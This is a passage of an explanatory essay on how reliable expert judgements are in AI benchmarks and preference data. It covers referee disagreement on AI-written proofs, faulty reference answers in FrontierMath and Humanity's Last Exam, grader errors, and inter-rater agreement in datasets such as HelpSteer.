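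Submission 8A was about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence among vectors. It relied on a claim that it presented as a known fact, citing two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The claim does not appear in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time working out how somebody might prove it. They agreed that a proof would take substantial work but debated whether the submission needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

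The referees of 8A had found the same gap, knew the same literature and had the same opinion about the missing claim. They still had to decide how promising the repair looked. That decision required a forecast about future research, and experts with identical knowledge can reasonably make different forecasts.

All three referees of submission 10C, on algebras of operators in infinite dimensions, asked for major revisions, so they count as agreeing completely in an agreement rate. Yet one of them placed it "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection". The submission did not prove the main technical result it needed, and cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. This referee thought the approach worked but that filling in the argument was far from routine. Another chose major revisions because two lemmas lacked correct proofs but the rest of the strategy seemed coherent.

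8A and 10C have similar flaws, because each proof uses a citation in place of its hardest part. The decision on 10C would also have been split if one of its three referees had leaned slightly the other way.

None of the summaries describes a submission that one referee would have passed and another failed. The referees of 1A disagreed over which of two passing grades to give, and the referees of 8A over which of two failing grades, so a developer collecting only pass/fail labels would have received the same label from every referee in both cases.

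### How sixteen proofs remained

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* used the second batch to test whether AI systems can find the errors in research-level proofs. It discarded one system's submissions and kept 16 proofs from the other three, 13 flawed and three correct. The filter removed nearly half of those three systems' proofs, but that share doesn't measure how often the referees disagreed, because the filter also removed proofs on which they agreed.

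A proof stayed in only if either every referee rated it "essentially flawless" or every referee rated it "major revisions". This excluded proofs that every referee placed under minor revisions. The editors put only three submissions under major revisions, so the 13 flawed proofs must include some that the referees rejected outright.

The discarded system was very likely Momus, because the First Proof organisers advised dropping a system whose proofs each contained a large number of errors, and the editors had rejected nine of the ten submissions from Momus. The other three systems submitted 29 proofs, of which 13 failed and 16 passed. If Momus was the discarded system, all 13 of these failures, including 8A, must have stayed in the test set, and the 13 excluded proofs must all have passed.

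The editors had decided on minor revisions for eleven of the excluded proofs. Referees had unanimously recommended minor revisions for six of these, and had differed mildly over exposition on another, 1A. For the other four, the summaries do not give every recommendation. The remaining two excluded proofs were among the five that the editors called essentially flawless, so at least one referee of each had presumably asked for minor revisions.

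The filter therefore removed mostly, and perhaps only, disagreement about whether a passing proof needed small repairs. The referees agreed on whether the proof passed in at least 23 of the 29 cases, and there is no sign that they disagreed in the other six.

Filtering for agreement can still make experts look more consistent than they are. Suppose two referees judge 100 proofs. Sixty are clear, and every competent referee gives the same verdict on them. The other 40 are borderline, and each referee is independently equally likely to say yes or no. On average, the two agree on 20 of the borderline proofs, so their overall agreement rate is 80 percent. If we keep only the 80 proofs they agree on, the rate rises to 100 percent.

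The 20 borderline proofs that remain passed the filter because their referees agreed by chance. A third referee would match the label on all 60 clear proofs and on about 10 of the 20 borderline ones, which is 87.5 percent of the filtered set overall. Someone who saw only the filtered labels couldn't tell which ones a new referee would be likely to overturn.

The filter for unanimity is also more likely to remove a proof that has more referees. In the same example, two referees agree about a borderline proof half the time, but three agree only a quarter of the time. First Proof assigned a third referee to the submissions that looked more intricate, so the filter tends to remove those more often.

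In this test set, the filter also removed the proofs closest to the pass mark. No referee wanted a correction to any of the passing proofs that remain, so an AI judge tested on these 16 proofs never has to pass a proof with a small, easily repaired error. The editors' test for minor revisions was meant to help with that decision.

Referees can also agree on a grade without having listed every error. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' comments into 24 distinct errors, and any other error that a tested system reports counts as a false alarm. The best method reported 66 percent of the listed errors in a single run, and 77 percent of the errors it reported were on the list. Some of the other 23 percent may have been real, since a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking for others.

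### The third batch

*From Solvers to Research* reports that referees in the third batch, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Under this scheme, the referees of 1A could have given the same score for correctness and recorded their disagreement under exposition. Separate scores would have helped less with 8A, where the referees disagreed about how to grade a gap in the mathematics.

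The shortage of referees remains. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their own system, Ansatz, on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems, whereas the four official systems together had passed only seven. An AI verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the problems, and they counted a partial result as a pass on the tenth. One of the accepted solutions is for Guth's problem, on which no official system had made substantial progress. Jiang and colleagues say that these outcomes differ from expert validation, which would require someone from the same small group of specialists to read the proofs.

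## Errors that expert reviewers share

If a question's writer and reviewers all make the same mistake, they won't disagree, so nobody has a reason to check the question again. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, but an audit in 2026 led to changes in 42 percent of them.

### How the FrontierMath error count grew

Epoch AI, a research group, built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a formula. A model was supposed to have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer.

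Other mathematicians then checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguities and rated its difficulty. Epoch also commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, but planned more reviews and rewards for finding mistakes.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave an estimated error rate of 7 percent for the original release. Epoch was correcting errors as it found them and knew of uncorrected ones in only 2 percent of problems, but it assumed a rate of 10 percent in its calculations to be cautious.

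The next estimate was far higher. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers still had to go through the whole set. A month later, Epoch released a second version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these counts, where Tier 4 is a separate set of especially difficult problems:

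| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch managed to repair nearly all the faulty problems in the lower tiers but dropped seven of the 19 in Tier 4.

### A wrong answer, a wrong question or a wrong program

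Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The 42 percent is the share of problems with at least one such error, and the share with a wrong reference answer could be much lower. Epoch's 2025 article listed three kinds of fault: a fatal ambiguity in the problem statement, a mistake in the answer key, and a mistake in the program that checks answers.

Suppose a problem is to count the ways to colour the corners of a square with three colours, where colourings that differ only by a symmetry of the square count as one. The author considers only rotations and records the answer 24. But reflections are symmetries too, and including them merges three pairs of mirror images, so the answer becomes 21. A model that answers 21 has solved the problem as written but is marked wrong. An editor would repair the problem by replacing "symmetry" with "rotation" and keeping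 the reference answer.

If the statement already included "rotation" but the author had miscounted and recorded 23, the editor would have to change the reference answer. If the statement and reference answer were both right but the program rejected "24.0" because of the decimal point, only the program would need fixing. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a similar grading program that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" wrong.

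Epoch AI had found two of these kinds of fault before the large review. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other had a faulty statement. Epoch corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems at the time, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

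Epoch also corrected the statement of one of its public sample problems after several models gave the answer 281718171540, which was right for the question as written. Models would not agree on a twelve-digit number by guessing, so when several give the same long answer and it differs from the reference, either they have made the same mistake or something is wrong with the problem.

### Why the second reviews found so few errors

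The second reviewers must have missed most of the faulty problems in their sample, because chance in sampling cannot explain the low estimate. If 42 percent of problems were faulty and reviewers caught every fault, the probability of finding at most one error in even a sample of 20 would be about 1 in 3,500.

The 5 percent figure is the share of problems in which a second reviewer found an error. It equals the true error rate multiplied by the reviewer's chance of noticing an error. If the true rate in the sample was 42 percent, that chance was about one in eight (0.05 / 0.42). This estimate is rough because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the reviewers in 2026 may have counted faults that earlier reviewers would have accepted.

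A low detection rate is less surprising given how long the problems take. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who solves the problem from scratch has to spend that time again. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but the reviewer then starts from the author's interpretation of the question and may never notice that the wording allows another. In the example of the square, a reviewer who reads "we count colourings up to rotation" in the solution will probably check the count of 24 and approve it.

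Long calculations are also prone to error. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and its author gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so nearly four in ten final answers could be wrong. The referees of First Proof could pass a proof with a small slip and ask for minor revisions, but in a problem with a single numerical answer, the same slip usually makes the reference answer wrong.

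Few people were in a position to notice the errors. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, looked at some of the research-level problems and said that they were "all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them. He was commenting on their difficulty and had not been asked to check the answers, but his reaction suggests how few mathematicians could review them. Epoch also kept all but 12 of the 350 problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training. This was sensible, but it excluded the readers who would normally find mistakes in published mathematics. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, did have access to many of the problems and solutions.

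Models in 2024 could not help much either, because none of the six that Epoch tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems. When a model fails nearly every problem, another failure is no reason to suspect the answer key. Failures became useful evidence about which problems to recheck only once models could solve most of the problems without errors in them.

### What a wrong reference answer does to a strong model's score

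A wrong reference answer takes a point from any model that solves the problem, so it costs strong models more than weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the reference answers to 20 of them are wrong. Three models take the test:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves, of the 80 sound problems | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Solves, of the 20 faulty problems | 18 | 10 | 10 |
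| Repeats the author's mistake | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Problems truly solved | 90 | 78 | 50 |
| Benchmark score | 72 | 76 | 40 |

Model A loses 18 points and model C loses 10, so A's lead over C shrinks from 40 points to 32. A perfect model would score 80, and a reader who didn't know about the faulty answers would conclude that a fifth of the problems were too hard for it.

Faulty answers of this kind mostly narrow the gaps between scores, as long as models never reproduce the author's mistakes. When a model does reproduce them, the ranking changes more easily. Model B solves 12 fewer problems than A but outscores it, because B makes the same mistake as the author on eight of the faulty problems. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that flawed questions can penalise better models and promote weaker ones. It adds that developers may then put money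 into the wrong model or hold back a good one.

The errors in FrontierMath seem to have lowered models' scores more than they changed the ranking. In its June newsletter, Epoch AI reported that scores rose across the board in version 2 while the ranking of models stayed similar. We should expect this if models seldom repeated the authors' mistakes, and the long answers made it hard to match a wrong reference answer by accident. Corrections can still change how models with close scores compare, even when the overall ranking stays similar. After the repairs of January 2026, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort had solved both repaired problems, while GPT-5.2 at the highest setting had solved only one.

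The correction also changes how to read Epoch's October 2025 analysis. The best single run scored 29 percent, but across all of Epoch's runs, 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57 percent, had been solved by at least one model. Epoch guessed that running all these models repeatedly would not raise the total above 70 percent. It set aside 10 percent of the problems as possibly faulty and concluded that the models probably could not solve about another 20 percent.

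The 10 percent allowance turned out to be far too low. Epoch later corrected or removed 43 percent of the problems in those tiers, the same share that no model had solved. The match must be partly a coincidence, since some sound problems were surely too hard for those models, and a model could earn credit on an ambiguous problem by reading it as the author did. But in the results, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that is too hard for every model. Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed, which could mean that the problems were too hard or that their answer keys were wrong.

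Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on version 2, scoring 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. At most 13 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 can therefore still have a wrong reference answer that differs from Fable 5's. Even a few such errors matter when scores are this high. If 3 percent of the problems had one, these errors would account for almost a quarter of the points Fable 5 lost on those tiers.

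A correction can favour the models that helped to find the error. If an AI reviewer makes the same mistake as a tested model, it may flag a correct answer as wrong. If a human reviewer then accepts the flag too readily, the tested model's wrong answer could replace the correct one. Epoch had people review the flags to prevent this, but the success of their review depends on working out the disputed step themselves.

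### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written benchmark, has the same problem as FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in 2025, and it contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed to give the author's answer.

That filter keeps the exam difficult, but it also concentrates mistakes. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong reference answer. If models answer 80 percent of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter leaves 190 of them. It also leaves all 50 faulty questions, provided no model gives the wrong reference answer. The error rate rises from 5 percent to 50 / 240, or about 21 percent, before reviewers read any questions.

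Auditors have since made several estimates for the exam. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with the reference answers to about 15 percent of the public questions. The error rate may differ from this figure, because an expert who disagrees with a reference answer may be wrong.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked only the exam's chemistry and biology questions without images. It used an AI system to search the scientific literature and had human experts evaluate a sample of the questions. In 2025 it estimated that 29 percent of the answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. FutureHouse objected that these atoms lasted for milliseconds and that oganesson is probably not a gas. It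 also pointed out that the exam's reviewers did not have to check an author's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

The organisers responded with their own expert review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and arrived at about 18 percent. The two reviews used different tests, and an answer can conflict with one published paper and agree with another, so the gap between 18 and 29 percent need not mean that either side was careless. Both figures come from fields where questions often depend on experimental findings, so they are a poor guide to the mathematics questions.

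In physics, one audit faulted 16 of 99 reference answers. With so few questions, the true error rate could be from about 10 to 25 percent. That rate would not apply to other questions if the auditors picked these 99 because models had failed them.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) avoided the selection problem by reviewing all 2,500 questions. Its reviewers certified fewer than 700 unchanged, repaired more than 1,100 and marked 689 "uncertain". Some of the repairs changed the wording of a question or its explanation, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers could not settle the matter, so these counts don't show that nearly three quarters of the reference answers were wrong. After the revision, the models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original statement or answer was wrong.

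### Which answers an audit examines

Auditing the answers that were marked wrong is efficient, because the most common effect of a faulty answer key is to mark correct answers wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined answers that a benchmark had marked wrong and sorted them into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors. Many of the grader errors were correct formulas that a program rejected because they were written in an equivalent form. Based on the regrading, the paper concludes that models are close to the maximum score on leading physics benchmarks.

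The benchmark errors include questions with a missing assumption, but only if the assumption is necessary and a reader cannot infer it. A question about a ball dropped from a tower needn't mention that air resistance is negligible. But a question about how fast a cylinder rolls down a slope has two defensible answers if it doesn't specify whether the cylinder is solid or hollow, because a solid cylinder accelerates a third faster than a thin hollow one. Physicists will sometimes disagree about what a reader can be expected to infer, so threshold differences affect this kind of audit too.

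Starting from failures also makes the correction one-sided, because nobody examines a wrong answer that got the point for matching a wrong reference. In the example with three models, auditors who looked only at model A's failures would find the 18 points it was wrongly denied. If they looked only at B's failures, they would find the 10 points it was wrongly denied but miss the 8 it received for wrong answers, so B would end up with 86 points instead of 78.

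*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a way to choose questions for review that uses models' successes as well as their failures. It applies statistics from measurement theory to the results of many models. Models that do well on the whole benchmark should usually do better on a sound question than models that do badly, so a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass deserves attention. A language model makes a first check, and experts then review the flagged questions.

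Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the questions the method flagged turned out to be flawed. This figure measures how much of the experts' time the method saves. The share of all questions that are flawed could be much lower, since the method picked out the suspicious ones, and the figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed. The method looks for unusual patterns in models' results, so it can't detect a flawed question if every model makes the same mistake as the question's author or if every model fails. It would have been of little use on FrontierMath in 2024.

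Audits are becoming more routine. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### When the judge is wrong: Omni-MATH

A grader can make a mistake even when the question is sound and the reference answer is correct. Work on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, shows how to separate grading mistakes from errors in the problems. In 2026, a team reviewed its 4,428 problems and edited 647 of them, or 14.6 percent. The edits addressed issues such as formulas that did not display properly, unclear wording and questions that a program could not easily grade, so the 14.6 percent is not a count of wrong answers. The team set aside another 247 problems as unsuitable for grading by exact answer, as a request for a proof would be, which left 4,181.

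The team then tested five leading models on the cleaned problems. Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade this benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each graded the answers. The tested models' scores and ranking differed between the two judges. Since both judges graded the same answers to the same problems, neither the tested models nor any remaining faults in the problems could have caused the difference.

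Human reviewers examined cases where the two judges disagreed about an answer to a clean problem, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of them. A benchmark's maintainers could correct its problems and still publish a misleading ranking if they kept the original judge.

The audit is good evidence that GPT-5 mini was the better of the two judges, but it does not give GPT-5 mini's overall error rate. If both judges rejected a correct answer in an unusual form, a reviewer who examined only their disagreements would not have seen it.

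## When a preference label mixes accuracy with other qualities

The graders of Omni-MATH only had to decide whether an answer was right. A rater giving a preference label chooses the better of two answers, and accuracy is only one reason to prefer an answer.

Raters who compare answers don't have to agree on a pass mark, but this helps only if they rank the answers by the same quality. When one answer is more accurate and the other is more complete, raters also have to decide how much each quality matters.

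### Two answers about a spinning skater

Suppose a student asks how a skater's spin changes when she pulls in her arms, and why. The skater starts at one turn per second, and pulling in her arms halves her moment of inertia, a measure of how far her mass lies from the axis.

Answer A explains that the ice exerts almost no twisting force on the skater, so her angular momentum, the moment of inertia times the rate of spin, stays the same. It concludes that she will turn twice a second, and adds that her energy also stays the same because nothing outside has pushed her. Answer B reads, in full, "She will turn twice a second, because angular momentum is conserved."

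Both answers give the right rate, but answer A's remark about energy is wrong. Rotational energy is half the moment of inertia times the square of the rate of spin. Halving the moment of inertia and doubling the rate therefore doubles the energy, and the skater's muscles supply the extra energy as they pull her arms inward.

Four physicists might compare these answers. One sees the error but chooses A, because it explains the physics and the student did not ask about energy. Another sees the error and chooses B, because an answer should not teach something false. A third misses the error and chooses A for its explanation. The fourth also misses it and chooses B for its brevity. Each answer gets two votes, and the labels don't record which physicists noticed the error or how much it mattered to them.

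Suppose that 80 percent of physicists would notice the error in answer A. If we asked whether answer A contains a false statement, two physicists would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. If we instead asked which answer is better, and those who noticed the error split evenly between the two answers while the rest all chose A, 60 percent would choose A. Two physicists would then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

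Choosing between two answers is sometimes no harder than checking them for errors. If the false remark were in answer B, nearly everyone would prefer A, including the people who missed the error. Raters disagree most when one answer is more accurate but the other is better in other ways.

### The first preference datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early OpenAI project in which hired labelers chose the better of two summaries. The researchers gave the labelers detailed instructions and feedback. They estimated that labelers and researchers agreed on 73 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model, excluding cases where either person was indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) quotes another estimate of 77 percent from the same project.

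The researchers did not agree with each other much more often. They agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, where one model had written both summaries, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, where a weaker model had written one summary and a person had written the other. They agreed about 95 percent of the time on cases they had discussed with each other.

InstructGPT (2022), a predecessor of ChatGPT, had to follow a much wider range of instructions. Its labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, according to the *Survey*. OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its researchers, so an unscreened group might have agreed less often.

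Anthropic also released preference data from its first assistant in 2022. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports what happened when 33 people from a graduate computer science course relabeled 720 of these comparisons, two people to each. They could choose either answer or state no preference. The two labelers made the same choice 59 percent of the time and chose opposite answers 19 percent of the time, and in the remaining 22 percent one of them had no preference. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, and half the comparisons came from the part of the dataset about harmlessness, so the result is only a rough guide to technical answers.

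### Specialists and long answers

For the 2023 paper *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs contained a popular human answer and one by OpenAI's GPT-3, and others contained a popular and a less popular human answer. The specialists took 15 to 30 minutes per question and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice.

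Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study with 698 questions. For each field, they hired three people who had or were studying for a degree in it to compare popular Reddit answers with GPT-4's answers. They used only about 15 percent of the questions to measure agreement.

| Field | 2023 study (Fleiss's kappa) | 2024 study (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.50 | 0.01 |
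| Chemistry | One specialist | 0.20 |
| Biology | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Technology | One specialist | 0.53 |
| Economics | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| History | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Law | One specialist | 0.59 |

Fleiss's kappa is a version of kappa for any number of raters. The physicists' agreement in 2024 was no better than chance, with an alpha of 0.01. They preferred GPT-4's answer 67 percent of the time, so this alpha means that two physicists agreed on only about 56 percent of questions. The low alpha isn't explained by one label being much more common than the other, which can push such coefficients towards zero, because the historians preferred GPT-4's answer 91 percent of the time and still reached 0.52.

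But the physics sample was small. Fifteen percent of the 94 physics questions is about 14, and if all three physicists judged those 14, changing one vote on a unanimous question would move alpha by about 0.1. The 2023 figure is no more reliable, since it comes from two physicists and 20 questions. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that specialists often disagree about long answers, but they can't show whether physicists disagree more than lawyers do.

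The physicists may have disagreed for reasons that had little to do with physics. Sachdeva and colleagues also asked their experts to mark the faults in each answer. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers did well on factual accuracy but worse on completeness and on references, a category that covers examples and analogies as well as links. If both answers to a question are largely accurate, a physicist has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which analogy a beginner will find useful, and training in physics gives little guidance on that.

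Xu and colleagues examined 50 of their specialists' justifications and 50 by non-specialists who had compared answers for an earlier OpenAI system, WebGPT. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the specialists' justifications and 20 of the non-specialists'. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the specialists' and 6 of the non-specialists'. The two groups had judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

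Even a well-reasoned preference can hide serious doubts about the preferred answer. One specialist compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head first and chose the one that covered both hormones and the environment, because the other gave only one theory. The specialist added that both answers had left out genetics, a third major cause. The preference label records only that the chosen answer was better.

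### How one dataset reaches 0.89 and another 0.43

The chip company NVIDIA has published some of the largest recent collections of specialist preferences. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required labelers to have a relevant degree to compare answers in science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to compare code. Three to five people labeled each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

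Lv and colleagues had 16 people compare long research reports, with at least three people per pair. All of them held at least a master's degree and had shown that they could read long analytical texts critically, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the report. Their agreement looks far worse than that of NVIDIA's raters:

| Labels | Coefficient | Value | Dissenting labels removed first? |
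|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Weighted kappa | 0.894 | Yes |
| HelpSteer3, code | Weighted kappa | 0.897 | Yes |
| Research reports, all topics | Fleiss's kappa | 0.428 | No |
| Research reports, science and technology | Fleiss's kappa | 0.476 | No |

The last column explains most of the gap. For each pair of answers in HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept only the three labels closest to each other, then dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. A label that differed from the rest was therefore usually removed before the coefficient was calculated.

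A filter like this produces high agreement even from random labels. Suppose five raters each pick a number at random from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 without reading the answers. At least three of them must favour the same answer, and three labels that favour the same answer are never more than two points apart. The filter therefore always has three labels to keep and never drops a pair.

If we keep any three labels from the majority side, the squared gap between two of them averages 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two labels drawn from the whole collection. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the first average divided by the second, or 6/7 (about 0.86). Choosing the three closest labels would raise kappa slightly. With only three random raters, the filter would drop 72 percent of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be 0.83.

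NVIDIA's raters were not guessing, as the company's previous dataset shows. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and reported agreement at each stage of filtering. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the most disputed 10 percent of pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, these steps removed about 30 percent of the original pairs.

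They describe the final figure as a sign of good reliability. It describes the labels that remain after filtering, but it greatly overstates how often a new rater would agree with them. A developer who wants to know how often two programmers prefer the same code needs the figure from before the filter. The HelpSteer3 figures also can't show whether specialists agree more than other people, because its general questions, which required no special qualification, had a kappa of 0.896. Dsouza and Kovatchev got a similar increase from a simpler filter. Their weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they dropped the 13 percent of comparisons on which their two raters disagreed most.

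The scales also differ. Suppose one rater finds the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better. On NVIDIA's scale, their ratings are two points apart out of a possible six. Weighted kappa squares that gap, so it counts as only a ninth of the worst possible disagreement. Lv and colleagues made their raters choose one report, with no ties allowed, so the same two people would have disagreed completely.

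The research reports were also harder to tell apart. Before raters compared them, reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each question. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models, some over a hundred times as large as others, so many of its pairs were probably easy to tell apart. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement was about 15 percentage points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones.

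The two projects also gave raters different priorities. NVIDIA told them to judge answers first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, then by clarity, and to use length and simplicity only as tie-breakers. In one example from its guidelines, about who won the 2024 European football championship, raters were to prefer an answer that named the right team, Spain, but got the date and city wrong over one that got only the team wrong. The first answer's two mistakes matter less than the second's one. Lv and colleagues asked their raters to put relevance to the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Accuracy was part of usefulness, not a separate item.

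Unfiltered agreement rates have changed surprisingly little. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time in 2022, and the readers of research reports agreed 71.4 percent of the time in 2026. When two choices are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so these rates correspond to about 0.45 and 0.43. The tasks were very different, so raters may have improved, but better-educated raters and more detailed guidelines have not obviously made it easy to judge which of two answers is better.

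Readers may agree slightly more when they can check accuracy. Among the research reports, agreement was higher on science and technology (0.476) and on law (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). The scores for science and technology and for the arts correspond to agreement rates of about 74 and 67 percent.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagree in two datasets of general requests to chatbots. MultiPref has four labels for each of 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has scores from three to five people for each of 12,000 pairs, including the disputed pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its release. Agreement between raters was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not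 counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
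| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have more than one cause of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that treating them as random noise is a mistake. This is convincing for general requests. For example, someone who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace might reasonably want either 50 words of advice or 350.

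Assuming the same of technical answers would be risky. Most of the example requests in the taxonomy have no single correct answer, and errors probably cause a larger share of the disagreements about requests that do have one. One request in HelpSteer2 was for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, a number whose powers produce every element of the group. One answer gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who doesn't know the sieve could easily prefer this answer for its confident explanation.

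Zhang and colleagues' category for errors also combines hard-to-detect errors, which raters may overlook, with threshold differences, where raters judge an error's importance differently. Sorting the causes of disagreement was a matter of judgement too. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more disputed pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

The reasons that NVIDIA's raters wrote down give a more direct view of technical answers. For HelpSteer3, the company counted how many explanations contained words associated with each quality:

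| Quality | Science and mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62% | 55% |
| Coherence | 57% | 54% |
| Length or detail | 34% | 38% |
| Complexity | 11% | 13% |

Counting words is a crude method because it misses reasons phrased in unusual ways, and a rater who mentions two qualities may have cared about only one. Still, even raters hired for their technical knowledge mentioned coherence nearly as often as correctness. The guidelines for code encouraged this, since raters were supposed to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. A programmer who prefers a readable function with a rare bug to a correct but cryptic one may be following the instructions.

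More detailed instructions might not capture everything that raters care about. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting real decisions about technical work, such as votes on answers at a mathematics forum and choices about which code to accept into a project. The first uses computer programs that check specific features, the second combines such programs with written criteria, and the third trains a model directly on the texts and the outcomes.

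The trained model predicted people's choices better than the written criteria and programs did. Spangher and colleagues use "shared preference" to mean the part of those choices that the trained model can predict, as opposed to personal taste and noise. Depending on the task, the written criteria and programs failed to capture 8 to 26 percent of the shared preference in mathematics and 8 to 28 percent in software. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations, such as criteria they had failed to discover, but they do not claim to have shown that the whole gap is knowledge people can't put into words. Their measure also concerns agreement that already exists, so we can't learn from it how often two mathematicians would choose differently.

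### Labels that do not record a preference

All these explanations assume that raters have a preference and that the label records it. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption, citing research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion. He called such replies non-attitudes.

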